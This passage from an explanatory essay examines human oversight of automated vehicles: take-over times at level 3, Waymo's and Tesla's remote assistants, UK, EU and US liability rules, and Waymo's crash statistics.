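In this case, human intervention turned a correct action into a wrong one. A designer could have the car refuse full acceleration towards a wall, but drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to get out of danger, and a car that resists the driver's input could cause a different kind of crash. Limiting the override in clear cases, such as when the street ends in a house 50 metres ahead, seems easier to defend than removing it altogether. Tesla's cars already detect some pedal mistakes, so the NTSB's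 final report should be useful if it explains why nothing prevented this one.

### Taking over on request

A level 3 system doesn't need the driver to watch the road. UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the US apply, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on a motorway. Except in an emergency, such a car must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop on its own. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the rule allows, it covers about 360 metres in that time. The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake enough to respond.

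Ten seconds is usually enough for a driver to take back the wheel. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. But the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, and people holding a phone or tablet took longer. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over with no urgency, the slowest needed 25.7 seconds.

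A driver who has taken back the wheel may not yet understand the traffic. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. Most of these figures come from simulators, where people expect something to happen. A driver who has been watching a film for an hour may respond more slowly, or may brake and steer promptly but in the wrong direction.

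The ten-second rule therefore works mainly because the car is designed to handle a driver who doesn't respond. Levels 2 and 3 differ in what happens if the person does nothing, which was the earlier test for whether a system is assistive. If a level 2 driver does nothing about a stationary Honda, her car hits it, whereas a level 3 car slows down and stops if its driver ignores a request. Someone who looks away at level 3 may be safer than someone who is supposed to be watching at level 2 but isn't.

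Stopping can also be dangerous. Both BlueCruise crashes involved cars standing in a motorway lane. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two more cases from October 2025, in which Teslas stopped on busy freeways and other vehicles hit them, killing both Tesla drivers. The reports show that driver assistance was on, but Tesla blacked out the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area. The software may have braked for no reason, or stopped because a driver was ill or asleep.

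Few people own a level 3 car. Mercedes' Drive Pilot, a level 3 system, is authorised on certain roads in California and Nevada, according to Land Line, but the German press reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving it out of its updated S-Class.

### The remote assistants of Waymo and Tesla

Robotaxis have no driver on board, so when a car's software can't interpret a blocked lane or a construction zone, it sends a request to a remote assistant. Waymo, the largest American operator, had said little about these assistants before a Senate hearing in February 2026, where its safety chief declined to say how many there were. The company then disclosed that about 70 are on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 vehicles, Futurism reports. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 include a separate American team that deals with collisions and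 the police.

Waymo's remote agents answer specific questions from the car and give advice, which the car "can decide to use or reject", but they don't drive it. This reverses the roles in assistive use, because the AI decides whether to accept a person's proposal.

There is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. If every car asked for help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, an agent would be busy for about 21 minutes in the hour. At three requests an hour, the work would take 64 minutes and the queue would keep growing. So either requests are fairly rare or the answers are very quick. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask. At Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles, the *New York Times* reported in 2023. That figure may be a poor guide to Waymo in 2026.

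Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, its operators in Austin and Palo Alto may drive a robotaxi remotely at up to ten miles per hour, according to Futurism, which cites one of the letters that seven companies sent to Senator Ed Markey. At that speed, a car moves more than two metres during a half-second signal delay, which is tolerable when pulling out of a junction but dangerous near a child. Tesla refused to say how often its operators take over, calling the number a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies hide such figures because they would show how far the cars are from true autonomy.

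These accounts also don't give the number of wrong answers, how long cars wait, or how often a car rejects correct advice. A company could publish these figures without revealing how its software works. The companies' safety records include their assistants' help, so the public can't tell how much of the record is due to the car.

### Is this oversight?

"Oversight" is a poor description of remote assistance if agents see a car only when it requests help. The inspection camera had the same limitation, since nobody saw the 9,700 bottles it passed. A robotaxi stops and requests help when it is uncertain, so it drives on if it is confident that a flooded road is merely wet. Waymo's agents have some of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, but apparently only after a request, and even then their advice isn't binding.

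Arguably, nobody could usefully oversee 43 moving cars. An agent who divided her attention equally would look at each for 1.4 seconds a minute, and would be no better able to oversee them than a distracted driver at level 2. It is sensible to design the car so that it doesn't need her. But companies should then describe her job as assistance, and not cite human agents as evidence that somebody is watching.

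Wrong advice can also do harm. Suppose a car stops behind a school bus and prompts a remote agent to say whether children are getting off. The agent looks at a dark image and answers no, overriding the car's correct decision to stop, and the car moves on. Markey's concern about agents abroad, who must hold a Philippine driving licence and meet an English standard, is partly about this kind of error. An American licence would help agents with local rules, but a better picture and permission to answer "I can't tell" would probably help more.

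The people best placed to oversee a fleet may be those who study its logs. If 30 cars request help at the same junction in a week, an engineer can correct the map or keep cars away from the junction. The change comes too late for those requests, but it can help cars on later trips. Gaube and colleagues would call this systemic oversight.

### Who answers for the car

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for a self-driving car. Before a car may legally drive itself, a company must take responsibility for how it drives, as its "authorised self-driving entity". Ministers must set safety principles under which such cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car drives itself, the person in the seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. She must still be fit to drive and remains responsible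 for matters such as insurance. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity lasts until the end of a transition period.

The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation, and withholding safety information can be a crime. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the car's insurer pays victims without waiting for the regulator to act, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Cars without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. An operator whose staff only responded to requests from cars might struggle to show that it was detecting problems. The government planned to have the newer Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested most of it.

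The UN's rules deal with the design of the car and leave criminal responsibility to each country. Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems, while Regulation 171 covers supervised systems and requires the car to warn drivers within seconds of their looking away. The Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, and an EU-wide vote could come in December at the earliest, according to Digital Trends. Denmark and Belgium have also provisionally approved it, although tests in both countries found that the cars had trouble with speed limits and signs, as Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports. Tesla has offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany's transport ministry found the American name misleading.

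In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the states mostly decide who may operate a driverless car and who gets the ticket. Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator for traffic offences, even if nobody from the company is in the car. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a notice of a driverless car's violation to its manufacturer. After robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas also adopted rules requiring licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

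The same model of car can therefore have different legal drivers. A private owner is responsible if their Tesla speeds past a school in Austin under FSD (Supervised), but Tesla is probably responsible if one of its robotaxis does. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition that alleges such speeding and links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and investigate further.

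### The case for removing the human

One argument for removing the supervising driver is that people supervise badly. Another is that driverless cars already seem to crash less than human drivers. Waymo claims that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, a rule requiring a supervising driver in every car would have to prevent many of the remaining crashes to be worth its cost, and the test-track results give little reason to expect that.

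The figure is Waymo's own. Futurism reports that critics accuse the companies of cherry-picking and point to mistakes that a human wouldn't make. Waymo chooses where and when it operates, while the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with bad brakes. Researchers also have to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, and a higher estimate makes the robotaxis look safer by comparison.

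Insurance claims are a second kind of evidence. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The people the cars hit make these claims, so a company can't reduce them by leaving crashes out of its reports. But Waymo's staff also helped write this study, and it covered far fewer miles.

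Serious crashes are rare enough for chance to affect the comparison. If robotaxis had three where human drivers would have had 30 over the same distance, that would be a 90% reduction. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 71% to 98%, which is large even at the low end. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. American drivers have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than two would be expected in 127 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower.

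On this evidence, Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. The evidence doesn't show that other companies' cars do, or that Waymo's will in snow or on roads it hasn't mapped. It is also weak support for cars that have only cameras, because Waymo's use lidar and radar as well. It supports removing the driver only where the car can handle every failure itself. The driver of a Ford using BlueCruise is an unreliable safeguard, but without one, nothing would stop the car from hitting the Honda.

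Victor and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their track experiments. They wanted automation that either doesn't rely on the driver at all or can't be mistaken for anything more than assistance. FSD (Supervised) meets neither condition, because it drives well enough that people may stop watching but still depends on them to watch.

Crash counts also leave out some of what drivers do. A driver who hears a siren can pull onto the pavement, read a firefighter's gesture or let a police officer lean in and move the car. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance by stopping in front of a fire station adds nothing to the injury figures because it has hit nobody. Texas's emergency plans are meant for such situations. If someone answers the phone, a remote assistant may be more useful here than anywhere else.
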